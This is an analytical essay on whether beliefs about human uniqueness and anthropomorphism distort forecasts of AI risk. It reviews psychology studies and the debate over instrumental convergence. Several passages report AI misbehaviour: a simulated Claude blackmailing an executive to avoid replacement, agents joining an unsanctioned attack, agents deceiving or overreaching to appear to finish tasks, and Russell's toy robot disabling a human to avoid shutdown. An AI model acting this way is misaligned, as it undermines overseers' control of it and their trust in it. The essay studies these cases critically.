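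Everyone would see the same graph of past scores for each task, so that nobody could miss the trend. An independent tester would promise in advance to publish the results, which removes any guessing about what companies will disclose. When the results came in, the researchers would calculate how far each person had underestimated AI on the tasks rated most human (H) and on the others (N). They would then compare strong and weak believers who had done equally well on the knowledge test:

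effect of the belief = (H − N for strong believers) − (H − N for weak believers)

Suppose that strong believers underestimate AI by 15 percentage points on the human tasks and 8 on the others, while weak believers underestimate it by 9 and 8. The gap between the two kinds of task is 7 points for strong believers and 1 point for weak believers, so the belief accounts for 6 points. General pessimism about AI cancels out because it raises the underestimates equally on both kinds of task. Any extra difficulty in predicting the human tasks also cancels out, because both groups forecast the same tasks. As a check, both groups could answer questions about batteries and carbon capture. If strong believers underestimated those technologies more than weak believers did, the questionnaire would be measuring distrust of technology rather than a belief about humans.

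The researchers could get a quicker answer from an experiment. They would show all participants the same rising curve of AI scores, but tell half that it came from a test of humour and half that it came from a test of fault-finding. If strong believers predicted a slower rise only under the humour label, their belief would be affecting the forecast. The forecast could still be right, because humour might be harder for machines, so the experiment could supplement the scored forecasts but not replace them.

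The study would need dozens of tasks from unrelated areas, over several years. With only a few tasks, a single breakthrough in language models could raise most of the scores at once, as it did in the tournament, and the study would provide little more than one independent test of the forecasts.

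## The belief that humans are exempt from hazards that threaten other species

Someone can correctly forecast what a technology will be able to do and still underestimate its danger, because they assume that humans would survive a disaster that wiped out other animals. This assumption would be a form of human exceptionalism. Psychologists have looked for it mainly in how people reason about animals and about climate change.

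### Using humans as the model for other animals

In a 1985 study in Boston, the psychologist Susan Carey taught children and adults that a person, a dog or a bee "has an omentum", and later asked them which other things had one. According to *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning* (Medin, Waxman and colleagues, 2010), four-year-olds who had learned the fact about people extended it to many other animals, especially those most like people, while those who had learned it about a dog or a bee extended it to few. Older children and adults extended it widely whichever example they had been taught. Carey concluded that all young children understand living things by comparing them with humans, and later have to replace this framework with one in which humans are one species among many.

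A simpler explanation is that city children know people much better than they know other animals. In Tokyo, children who raised goldfish generalised from goldfish as well as from people. Medin and Waxman's team closely repeated Carey's procedure with children in Chicago, in a rural part of Wisconsin and on the neighbouring Menominee reservation. The young Chicago children showed Carey's pattern, but neither group of rural children did.

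Urban children do not start out with human-centred reasoning either, but seem to pick it up between the ages of three and five. In 2010, Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin adapted the task for three-year-olds. One of their experiments involved 64 urban children, according to Boise State Public Radio (2016). The five-year-olds favoured humans as a basis for generalising, but the three-year-olds showed no sign of this.

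Children can also drop this human-centred reasoning quickly. Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Humans (really) are animals*, taught 62 five-year-olds from the Chicago area that either dogs or people have "andro" inside them. An experimenter then read to each child for three minutes from a Berenstain Bears story, in which bears wear clothes and have birthday parties, or from an animal encyclopedia. Children who had heard the story reasoned as Carey's four-year-olds had, while those who had heard the encyclopedia generalised from dogs as well. The test followed within minutes, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

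Using humans as the model for other animals is different from believing that humans are exempt from what happens to other species. To show a belief in exemption, a researcher has to find people who readily extend a danger from one species to others but not to humans. Carey's four-year-olds did not show this pattern, because they were reluctant to extend a fact about dogs either to people or to other animals.

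Some children seem to set humans apart in this way. Medin and colleagues mention an experiment in which children who first learned a fact about an animal typically did not extend it to people, and often remarked that "humans are not animals". Children who first learned the fact about a person almost never said this.

### What students and scientists expected of climate change

The psychologists Nicole Betz and John Coley investigated whether adults believe that humans are exempt from hazards that threaten other species. In a conference abstract, *Thinking of Humans As Exceptional May Decrease Concern about the Environment* (2018), they used "anthropocentric thinking" and "human exceptionalism" as synonyms. In *Human Exceptionalist Thinking about Climate Change* (2022), they distinguished the two and focused on exceptionalism.

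In the first of Betz and Coley's two studies, 54 undergraduates at Northeastern University in Boston rated how likely humans and twelve other organisms were to have various properties, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The other organisms included polar bears, alligators, hummingbirds, salmon, coral and magnolia trees. Betz and Coley averaged the ratings within six groups, such as birds and plants. Twelve environmental scientists rated the same organisms on climate change only.

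| Property | Students' ratings of humans | Scientists' ratings of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes to climate change | Far above every other group | Far above every other group |
| Emits greenhouse gases | Above every other group | No different from other groups |
| Will lose habitat because of climate change | Below every other group | Above birds and plants, and below no group |
| Will face extinction because of climate change | Below every other group | Below other mammals, reptiles and invertebrates, and level with birds, fish and plants |

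The students thought humans, other mammals, reptiles and birds were about equally likely to breathe, have a heart and get energy from other organisms. They evidently knew that humans are animals, and treated them as a special case only when asked about climate change.

Betz and Coley also asked both groups how much they agreed with statements such as "humans will be impacted by climate change very differently than other species". On average, the students agreed slightly with the climate statements and the scientists disagreed. These answers are harder to interpret than the ratings, because someone who expected humans to suffer most could also agree with the statement.

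### When it is right to single humans out

Treating humans as an exception is sometimes correct. No other species is changing the climate as people are, and both the students and the scientists recognized this. The two groups also agreed, to a similar extent, that humans have unique attributes that will influence how climate change affects them. Even their disagreement over greenhouse gases may come from the wording. Betz and Coley point out that the scientists may have reasoned that all living things emit carbon dioxide, while the students may have been thinking of who emits an unusual amount.

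On extinction, the scientists thought three of the six groups were more at risk than humans, so by their standard the students were wrong only about the other three (birds, fish and plants). The students' view also has some support, because humans number in the billions, live in almost every climate and can eat many foods, and such traits tend to protect any species from extinction. A biologist who gave no weight to human intelligence might still rank humans among the animals least at risk. But that argument doesn't fully explain the ratings, because the plant group included algae, which are also abundant and widespread.

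The answers about habitat loss are better evidence of a mistake. The scientists thought humans were more likely to lose habitat than birds or plants, while the students thought humans were the least likely of all. Perhaps some students didn't think of a house or a town as a habitat, since people mostly use the word for animals and plants. The result would then partly reflect how students understood the word, though that usage itself separates humans from other species.

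How serious the students' errors were depends on how much the scientists knew. Most of the scientists worked in fields such as ecology, environmental science and geology. They should know what warming does to coral or turtles, but may know less about farming, medicine and politics, which also affect whether humanity survives. Many were still doctoral candidates. (The paper reports twelve scientists but counts eight candidates and six people with doctorates, so one of the numbers must be wrong.) With only twelve raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference between humans and birds.

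Where the students' ratings were wrong, the cause could be something other than a belief about humanity's place in nature. Betz and Coley suggest that people may be biased towards optimism, may want to believe that the innocent will not suffer, or may find the subject too distressing to think about. People also rarely discuss how climate change will affect humans. A student who has seen many pictures of stranded polar bears and few of displaced people might give these ratings without believing that humans are superior to other species.

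### Hurricanes and concept maps

Betz and Coley ran their second study in late 2018, shortly after Hurricane Florence struck North Carolina and Hurricane Michael struck Florida. The participants were 101 Northeastern undergraduates, about half of them studying environmental science or a related subject. Students who agreed more with the exceptionalist statements were less likely to attribute the hurricane damage to climate change and felt less close to the victims. They were also less favourable towards protecting the climate and reported fewer environmentally friendly habits.

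The results for the ratings of humans and other organisms were different. Students who saw a larger gap between humans and other species also felt less close to the hurricane victims, but the size of the gap was unrelated to their views on the damage, their attitudes or their habits. The difference matters because rating humans and other organisms is closer to judging risk than agreeing with general statements is.

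The association between exceptionalism and feeling distant from the victims is also odd, because a person who sets humans apart from other animals might be expected to feel closer to other humans. Some students may have been less interested in the subject, or their politics may have influenced all their answers. The analyses did not include political views.

Betz and Coley then tested for mediation, that is, whether exceptionalism was related to attitudes and habits through views about hurricane damage. They proposed that exceptionalists fail to connect extreme weather with climate change and therefore see less reason to act. The indirect link from exceptionalism to attitudes was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to −0.04), and the indirect link to habits was −0.07 (−0.15 to −0.03). The remaining direct links were not statistically significant, so Betz and Coley concluded that views about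 hurricane damage fully explained the relationship.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimated direct links were −0.15 for attitudes and −0.12 for habits, both larger than the indirect links. If the figures are on the same scale, the indirect route accounts for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15), or about 38%, of the link with attitudes and about 37% of the link with habits. In a sample of 101 people, a real link of 0.15 can easily fail to reach significance.

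The direction of causation is also uncertain. Betz and Coley acknowledge that seeing hurricane damage as a result of climate change might make people less exceptionalist, rather than the reverse. They also mention a continuing debate about attributing weather events to climate change, so a student who did not blame climate change for the damage was not necessarily mistaken.

The study also included an experiment in which each student drew a concept map, a diagram of ideas joined by lines and arrows, showing the causes and effects of climate change. The researchers suggested a few ideas to start with, including fossil fuels and sea level rise. A random half drew the map before answering the other questions, and the rest drew it afterwards. All but one of the students included human causes, but only about half included effects on humans.

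Students who drew the map first saw a smaller gap between humans and other organisms. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores. Drawing the map first did not change agreement with the exceptionalist statements, concern about climate change, views of the hurricanes, attitudes or habits.

Even the effect that did appear was not clearly an improvement. The researchers found no sign that the map narrowed the gap more for the effects of climate change than for its causes. The scientists in the first study also put humans far above other species as contributors to climate change, so students who narrowed that gap may have become less accurate. An exercise that makes people see humans as more like other species will correct their mistakes only where the similarity is real.

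The gap score also ignored direction. If one student rates humans' extinction risk two points above that of other species and another rates it two points below, each has a gap of two, so the average gap is two even though the students hold opposite views. Scores calculated this way will average above zero even when people disagree at random. The second study therefore does not confirm the first study's main finding, that students think humans are safer than other species.

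### Later research

In *Mental Models Matter*, Kim and Coley (2025) later recruited a larger and more varied group of 500 people in the United States, half of them students and half online workers. They analysed the answers of 287 after removing those who failed attention checks or gave poor responses. Each participant read about a forest, a salt marsh or a city park, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the people in a nearby city affected it and how much it affected those people. The ratings averaged about 85 for people's effect on nature and 62 for nature's effect on people.

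People who believed more strongly in human exceptionalism thought nature affected people slightly less, with a correlation of −0.17. Kim and Coley see this as similar to the earlier finding that students thought humans would escape the effects of climate change. But the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The question also did not ask about danger, and nature can affect people in harmless ways, such as when a park gives them somewhere to walk.

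Exceptionalists were also less willing to support laws and community efforts to protect the ecosystem. Conservatives tended to score higher on exceptionalism (a correlation of 0.36), and when Kim and Coley controlled for conservatism, the direct link between exceptionalism and support for protection was no longer significant. An indirect link remained, because exceptionalists were less inclined to value nature for its own sake. This is further reason to suspect that politics explains part of what Betz and Coley found after the hurricanes.

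Pizza and Kelemen (2023), at Boston University, used some of the same questions in *Are Humans Part of the Natural World?* They asked 189 American adults aged 18 to 25, mostly from cities and suburbs, what they meant by "nature", and only 12% mentioned humans. When participants sorted pictures into "part of nature" and "not part of nature", 51% put both a baby and an adult in nature, whereas almost everyone included the squirrel, the worm and the plants.

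The participants also rated ten of Betz and Coley's statements, such as "Humans are the most highly evolved species". Their average score was close to the midpoint of the scale. Those with higher scores thought environmental damage was less wrong, even after Pizza and Kelemen controlled for exposure to nature and other differences. But whether participants left humans out of nature did not predict their moral concern. The belief in human superiority seems to have mattered, rather than the idea that humans and nature are separate.

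Pizza and Kelemen's study supports the link between exceptionalism and environmental attitudes, using a different sample and measure of concern. But they did not ask how likely humans were to lose their habitat or die out, so their study is not a replication of the finding about exemption.

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, many of them undergraduates, and the research on children suggests that results would differ elsewhere. In Northeastern University's *Human exceptionalism hinders environmental action, Northeastern scientists conclude*, Coley doubts that exceptionalism is built into human thinking, and Kim says some research suggests that people learn it from their culture. If so, a forecaster's upbringing may influence how safe humanity seems to them.

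### Hazards that humans build

None of these studies covered hazards that people build, such as engineered viruses, nuclear arsenals or AI systems. It is therefore an open question whether people who think climate change threatens humans less than other species think the same about dangerous technology. There are reasons to expect either answer.

Climate change is an unintended product of human activity. The students in the first study rated humans as by far the largest contributors to it, yet still thought humans the least likely to suffer from it. So knowing that people caused a hazard does not by itself remove the belief that people will escape it.

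People may also believe that humans are exempt from extinction, whatever the cause. Kim and Coley describe earlier research in which urban children, their guardians and medical students firmly believed that humans are inherently protected from dying out. Anyone who believes this would be expected to discount every route to extinction, including those that begin in a laboratory. The idea that humanity could not die out has a long history and may influence even people who have never compared humans with other species.

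The main argument against extending the finding to technological risk is that people may feel safe because they expect human intellect or technology to protect them, as Betz and Coley suggest. That expectation is reasonable in a drought, since people, unlike wolves, can dig wells and import food. It is much less reassuring when the technology is the danger. A machine that could outthink people would have the same advantage over them that they have over wolves, so someone who believes that intelligence keeps humans safe should find it particularly alarming.

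The comparison with other species may also matter less for an engineered virus. A question about climate change and polar bears prompts people to contrast humans with animals. An engineered virus might infect only people, and it would then be accurate to treat humans as a special case, though as the most endangered species rather than the safest. Researchers who simply replaced climate change with such a virus in their questions would learn little about exceptionalism.

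A fairer comparison would keep the physical danger the same and change only its origin. Both an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or soot, block sunlight and ruin harvests. If participants read that the darkness would be equally deep and long in both cases, their beliefs about the cause would explain any difference between the cases in how they rated humans' chances of survival relative to those of rats or deer.

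Most Americans tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, so they do not seem to think humans are exempt from extinction. But the pollsters did not ask about other species, and some respondents who thought extinction unlikely may have thought so because they believe humans always survive.

Even if the belief extends to technology, nobody can yet say how much it would lower a risk estimate. The students rated likelihood on a seven-point scale, and a one-point difference could represent a small or very large difference in probability.

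## Reading human motives into machines

People who accept that humans could die out like any other species still have to decide whether a capable machine would harm them. They can judge the danger from another person by imagining what that person wants. Doing the same with a machine is anthropomorphism, and it can raise or lower their estimate of how likely a capable machine is to harm them.

The probability that a machine harms people by its own actions is the probability that it acts against them multiplied by the probability that they fail to stop it. Suppose two forecasters agree that people would fail half the time. One pictures the machine as an ambitious rival, puts the chance that it acts against people at 40%, and gets 20%. The other pictures a loyal assistant, puts it at 2%, and gets 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, although neither has considered how the machine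 works.

### The argument that fear of AI is a projection

Some sceptics think the fear of AI is itself a human-centred mistake. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that tales of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it doesn't supply the goal. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him attributing despots and serial killers to circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. On this view, a machine without that history has no reason to develop the same urges.

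The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. We tend to assume that the two belong together because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain social dominance. They suggest that we would more easily see the two as separate if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

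In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry extends the argument from dominance to survival. He starts from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected. Boudry argues that evolved creatures protect themselves because those that didn't left fewer descendants, but that AI systems are more like domestic animals, since developers choose which ones to keep and favour the obedient. He and Simon Friedrich had argued this earlier in *The Selfish Machine*. He makes an exception for machines that copy themselves without human control, because natural selection would act on them, and he thinks governments should probably ban such machines.

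These arguments show that nobody should infer a lust for power from intelligence alone, but not that capable machines would be safe. Explaining why people find an idea frightening does not settle whether it is true, and a machine could endanger people without wanting to rule them.

### Why harm might not require a human drive

The best-known reply comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that very different goals give a machine reasons to take some of the same intermediate steps, an idea that Bostrom called instrumental convergence. The argument runs as follows:

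1. A machine chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, which could be as dull as making paperclips.
2. If someone switches the machine off or changes its goal, the original goal will probably not be achieved. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent both.
3. More money, computing power and skill would help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them.
4. People can switch it off, change its goal and compete with it for resources. If it is capable enough, it has a reason to take away their power to do so.

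None of these steps requires hatred, ambition or fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a toy problem in a 2019 exchange on Facebook. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In Russell's problem, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

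If the human would intervene with probability p, a robot that leaves the button alone succeeds with probability 1 − p, while one that presses it is certain to succeed. Pressing the button improves the robot's chance of success whenever p is above zero, and the same holds if the robot's task is forecasting the weather.

Zador objected that real people would retaliate, or would build other robots to protect them. Suppose an attempt to disable the human backfires and ruins the task with probability q. The robot then gains by pressing the button only if q is smaller than p. With p at 1% and q at 20%, it should leave the human alone. But q depends on how the machine's abilities compare with ours. If the machine became so capable that q fell to 0.1%, it would gain by pressing the button, even with the same goal. Zador's objection is strong for weak machines but weakens as they improve, so years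 of good behaviour would not show that more capable machines would be safe.

LeCun's main answer was that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a robot without safeguards. He is right in the toy problem. If the robot's objective counts harm to the human as a loss of h, measured in cups of coffee, the robot gains from pressing the button only when p − q is greater than h. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, a penalty larger than one cup of coffee is enough to remove the robot's incentive to press it.

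Outside the toy problem, developers would have to think of every harmful action they want to penalise. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid. He also cited LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. To Russell, this showed that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very foolish people would do. But Facebook was able to correct the objective, and LeCun expects developers to correct AI systems in the same way.

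Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the dispute was mainly about whether people can make machines' objectives match human values. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If Bengio was right, the two sides disagreed about engineering and about how much risk is tolerable, and neither question depends on whether machines resemble ambitious primates. An AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout later reviewed the exchange and often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but found much confusion on both sides.

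### Whether "a mind with goals" is another human model

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument assumes that a machine has goals, and some critics think this assumption again models machines on humans. Boudry says that the word "goal" invites projection, because people and animals carry their aims from one situation to the next. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and it will not resist being unplugged just before checkmate. Boudry also says that present language models are indifferent to interruption.

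The chess program is a weak counterexample. It represents only the board, so it could not protect itself from being unplugged, whatever its goals were. The dispute is about machines that make plans about the world and represent the fact that they have an off switch.

Boudry's stronger point is that goals can have limits. He recommends that developers tell a machine to pursue its task only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and that they set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. This could work, but a machine that scores nothing when it is stopped has a reason to keep people from giving the order, and one that scores as much for being stopped as for finishing may try to get itself stopped. The penalty for resistance also deters only the resistance that developers can detect. Boudry recommends these measures but doesn't predict that developers will adopt them.

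The argument about "almost any goal" also depends on the assumption that the goals training produces are typical of all possible goals. Suppose a machine can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine others open. If its goal ranked the ten outcomes at random, there would be a nine in ten chance that its favourite required staying on. But the risk depends on the goals that training actually produces, and developers don't choose those at random. They can try to train a machine that ranks obedience to a shutdown order first.

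Goal-seeking is probably not a specifically human trait. The writer Michael Shermer claimed that prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy with human nature, because computers have no emotions. Olle Häggström replied that a heat-seeking missile steers towards its target without feeling aggression. The example shows that a machine can pursue a goal and do harm without a human mind. However, it does not support the claim about self-preservation, because the missile destroys itself when it hits its target.

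Language models complicate the argument from evolution, because they learned from text written by evolved creatures. Boudry discusses a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. He regards this as role-play, because the scenario was full of hints and the model continued the story as its training data suggested. He may be right, but he accepts that a model's ability to imitate human deceit is reason enough not to give it free access to someone's email or bank account. If a model acts out a human motive with real consequences, a forecaster who expected that motive will have predicted its behaviour correctly.

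Agents have since misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that joined an unsanctioned attack in July apparently did so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, which fits the instrumental account better than a humanlike drive to dominate. An earlier report, METR (2026), had found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. These findings support Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about removing obstacles to a task, but their claim about accumulating power is still mostly a prediction.

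### Films and the supply of worry

Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça criticise the fear of AI for a different reason: they think it is influenced too much by films. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), they borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers credit them with exceptional powers. They think some threats have charisma too. Their main example is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

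Agar and Vilaça distinguish two kinds of causes for increased worry about a threat: intrinsic causes, which provide new evidence about it, and extrinsic causes, such as a well-acted film, which do not. For example, a television series about a fungus that nearly wipes out humanity made many people wonder about fungal pandemics, though no fungus of the genus it depicts is known to infect any mammal. Agar and Vilaça also rely on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If people worry too much about Skynet, they will worry less about climate change, which makes a less exciting story.

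This does not refute Omohundro and Bostrom. Agar and Vilaça accept that a superintelligent machine is possible, and they say they do not analyse how likely one is or how soon it might come. Without that analysis, they can show that some of the worry has a poor source, but not that people worry too much. They count ChatGPT's achievements as an intrinsic cause for a little more concern. By the same test, evidence of agents attacking other companies' systems would be another such cause.

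Their argument is more useful as a warning about which dangers come to mind. Skynet is a villain with a purpose, and a forecaster who has absorbed its story may give too much probability to a machine that turns on its makers and too little to one that does damage during an ordinary task. The films could therefore distort the probability given to each danger even if the total were about right.

### Expecting kindness or common sense

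People can also lower the harm term by assuming that a capable machine would share human decency. Yudkowsky described this error in his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*. His main example is the belief, held by some biologists before the 1960s, that predators would restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. When Michael Wade later selected for small populations of beetles in a laboratory, the beetles evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae.

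Yudkowsky's explanation is that the human brain discards some solutions before they reach awareness. Someone who expects a food shortage may think of having fewer children, but eating the neighbours' children will not occur to them. People then take the best of the remaining options and assume that any other process would choose it too. Natural selection does not discard options this way, and Yudkowsky warns that an AI might not either. For example, an AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might stop registering patients, whereas a human manager would think of hiring nurses.

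The comparison with beetles fits language models less well than it fits natural selection. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers train them further on human judgements of their answers, so they have had some chance to learn the filter. A person who expects a chatbot to suggest hiring nurses is making a reasonable guess from experience. It is much less clear that the filter would survive in a system under strong pressure to score well on a task.

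In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker rejected the idea that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He wrote that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". This is a good objection to stories in which a superhuman machine misunderstands a simple request. But a machine can understand what people want without acting on it, as a swindler does with his victims. Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something, so by his own account a machine's intelligence cannot guarantee that it wants what we do.

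Some writers have gone further and predicted that machines will be grateful to us. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes one who argues that machines would remember us as their parents, and that children don't usually kill their parents. But human children inherit their capacity for attachment from ancestors whose survival depended on it. If machines cannot inherit ambition because they did not evolve, the same reasoning rules out inheriting this attachment.

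### How each side accuses the other

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey collects dozens of sceptical arguments and replies to each. It shows how often the two sides accuse each other of the same mistake. Sceptics say that worried people imagine machines as conquerors. The survey answers that sceptics imagine machines as dogs, grateful children or compassionate sages. When Pinker remarks that AI might just as well develop along female lines and solve problems with no desire to dominate, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this one speculation set against another. (Boudry, who quotes a similar joke by Pinker, admits in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation.)

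The assumption that machines will pursue a fixed objective has been criticised for making AI too human, and so has an alternative to it. Magnus Vinding, whom the survey cites, objects that the assumption makes AI too similar to a human mind by treating it as a single coherent system. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects machines to be optimisers only in the way that humans are, not the relentless maximisers of the classic arguments. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that Shah wrongly assumes machines will be like us.

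Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy coin the term "negative anthropocentricism" for two habits they find among sceptics. The first is to treat abilities such as consciousness or humour as exclusively human, and to take comfort from machines' lack of them. They reply that most safety researchers are not worried about whether a deadly superintelligence would have a superior sense of humour. The second is to forget that a machine unlike us would be harder to predict and control.

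The survey is a work of advocacy. It sorts the sceptics' arguments by type of error, which presupposes that they are mistaken. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also find grounds for alarm whether or not machines resemble us. They say that machines unlike us will be unpredictable, and that any humanlike features machines develop may include deception and manipulation. Either could be true, but reaching the same conclusion from opposite premises does little to show how large the risk is. Unpredictability should make a forecaster less certain, which could raise a very low estimate of the risk or lower a very high one.

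Sceptics and worriers agree on more than these exchanges suggest. Pinker's claim that intelligence does not determine goals is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Sceptics use it to show that a highly intelligent machine need not have power as a goal, and worriers use it to show that such a machine need not have human welfare as one. Both conclusions follow, so the harm term depends on which goals developers give their machines, by design or by accident, and on what the machines do to achieve them.

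### What people find threatening in a machine

These arguments are mostly about what experts ought to believe. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested which imagined qualities make ordinary people see AI as harmful. They separated autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. HAL appears to have both, so a viewer who fears HAL could be reacting to either.

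In four preregistered experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional smart assistant that does calculations and finds information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze entered the room, it switched from doing mathematics to reading about wind and heat. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for hours. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

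Participants rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The effects for the last two experiments were converted from the reported test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
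|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Up by 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Up by 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Up by about 0.24 | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | Up by about 0.11 | None detected |

Autonomy raised perceived harm slightly in every experiment. In the first, the difference was about half a point on the seven-point scale. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in answers.

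Sentience raised perceived harm only in the experiment that gave no information about autonomy. In that experiment, participants who read about a sentient Corion also rated it about 37 points more autonomous, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read about an unfeeling one. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may have inferred that a machine with feelings would also act for itself, and felt threatened by that. The later experiments described both capacities, which left less to infer, and the effect of sentience disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues also mention that news about AI may have changed people's reactions after the release of ChatGPT.

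Participants responded more consistently to a Corion that sets its own goals and can switch itself on, which is closer to what worries Russell, than to one with strong emotions and an unfair boss. This is some evidence against the claim that public fear of AI is only a projection of human feelings. If the fear came mainly from imagining a machine with human passions, the emotional Corion with the unfair boss should have seemed more dangerous. But people can also base their idea of an autonomous machine on humans, and some participants may have pictured a wilful employee.

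The result also differs from the experiments that Giger and colleagues reviewed, in which machines made people uneasy by appearing to feel but not by appearing to plan and act. Feeling uneasy around a machine and expecting AI to do harm are separate reactions, and only the expectation belongs in a risk estimate. However, participants rated the harm they expected from AI in general after reading about one imaginary assistant, and they were not asked how probable or severe that harm would be. Describing Corion as autonomous also had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tried it.

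## Beliefs about humanity's place in the universe and in time

People's beliefs about history can also lead them to misjudge a technology's danger, regardless of what they think a machine would want. Those who assume that the universe will always contain humans have little reason to fear any extinction risk, while those who believe that their own generation will settle humanity's fate may fear such risks too much. Critics have called both beliefs self-important.

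### Why a permanent end was hard to conceive

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that until a few centuries ago nobody had the idea of human extinction, in which the universe carries on for ever without people. Stories about the end of the world are much older, but in them something of value always survives, in an afterlife, among the gods or in a new creation.

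Moynihan's main explanation, which he also gives in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), is the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen will happen. Today we usually call something possible if it involves no contradiction, even if it never happens, but many ancient thinkers called a thing possible only if it happens at some time. On their view, a species that disappears must eventually return, given endless time. In Moynihan's reconstruction, Aristotle reasoned that a species that could vanish for good would already have done so, because it has already had infinite time.

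The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of sea-creature fossils found on Malta and Paros. According to Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), he concluded that the earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and that each wet phase kills all humans, who reappear when the land dries out. Salon describes this as extinction in the weak sense because it is temporary, whereas extinction in the strong sense is permanent.

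The Roman poet Lucretius gave a different argument in *De Rerum Natura*, around 50 BC. He held that atoms and space are infinite and that our world formed when atoms happened to collide and stick together. He concluded that the same thing must have happened elsewhere, producing other worlds with, in William Ellery Leonard's 1916 translation, "still other breeds of men". He added that nothing in nature is the only one of its kind. Lucretius expected our own world to end, and thought the earth was already so worn out that it could barely produce small creatures, though it had once produced enormous ones. But if he was right about the other worlds, humankind would not end with ours.

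This belief made extinction seem impossible, but it applied equally to horses and flies, so it was not human exceptionalism. Lucretius even started from the modest premise that humans were an ordinary product of nature, and inferred that there must be more of them.

Later versions were more human-centred. From the seventeenth century, educated Europeans increasingly accepted that the earth is one planet among many, but Moynihan reports that they generally presumed the others were full of humanlike beings. They were treating humans as the standard product of nature, which is close to what Mylius calls anchoring.

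### Fossils and the irreversibility of evolution

People could not think of human extinction as permanent until they accepted that species die out and never return. Fossils established that species die out. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested in the 1680s that geological disasters had wiped out prehistoric species, but few agreed with them. In the 1740s, naturalists puzzled over the remains of huge animals from Siberia and America. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier later showed that such bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons, and by 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

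Fossils alone were not enough to lead people to the idea that humanity could disappear forever, as the case of Xenophanes shows. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1796 that the small chance of a comet hitting the earth would add up over long periods, but he expected civilisation to emerge again afterwards. The philosopher Baron d'Holbach had already written in the 1770s that our species would disappear irreversibly if the earth were destroyed.

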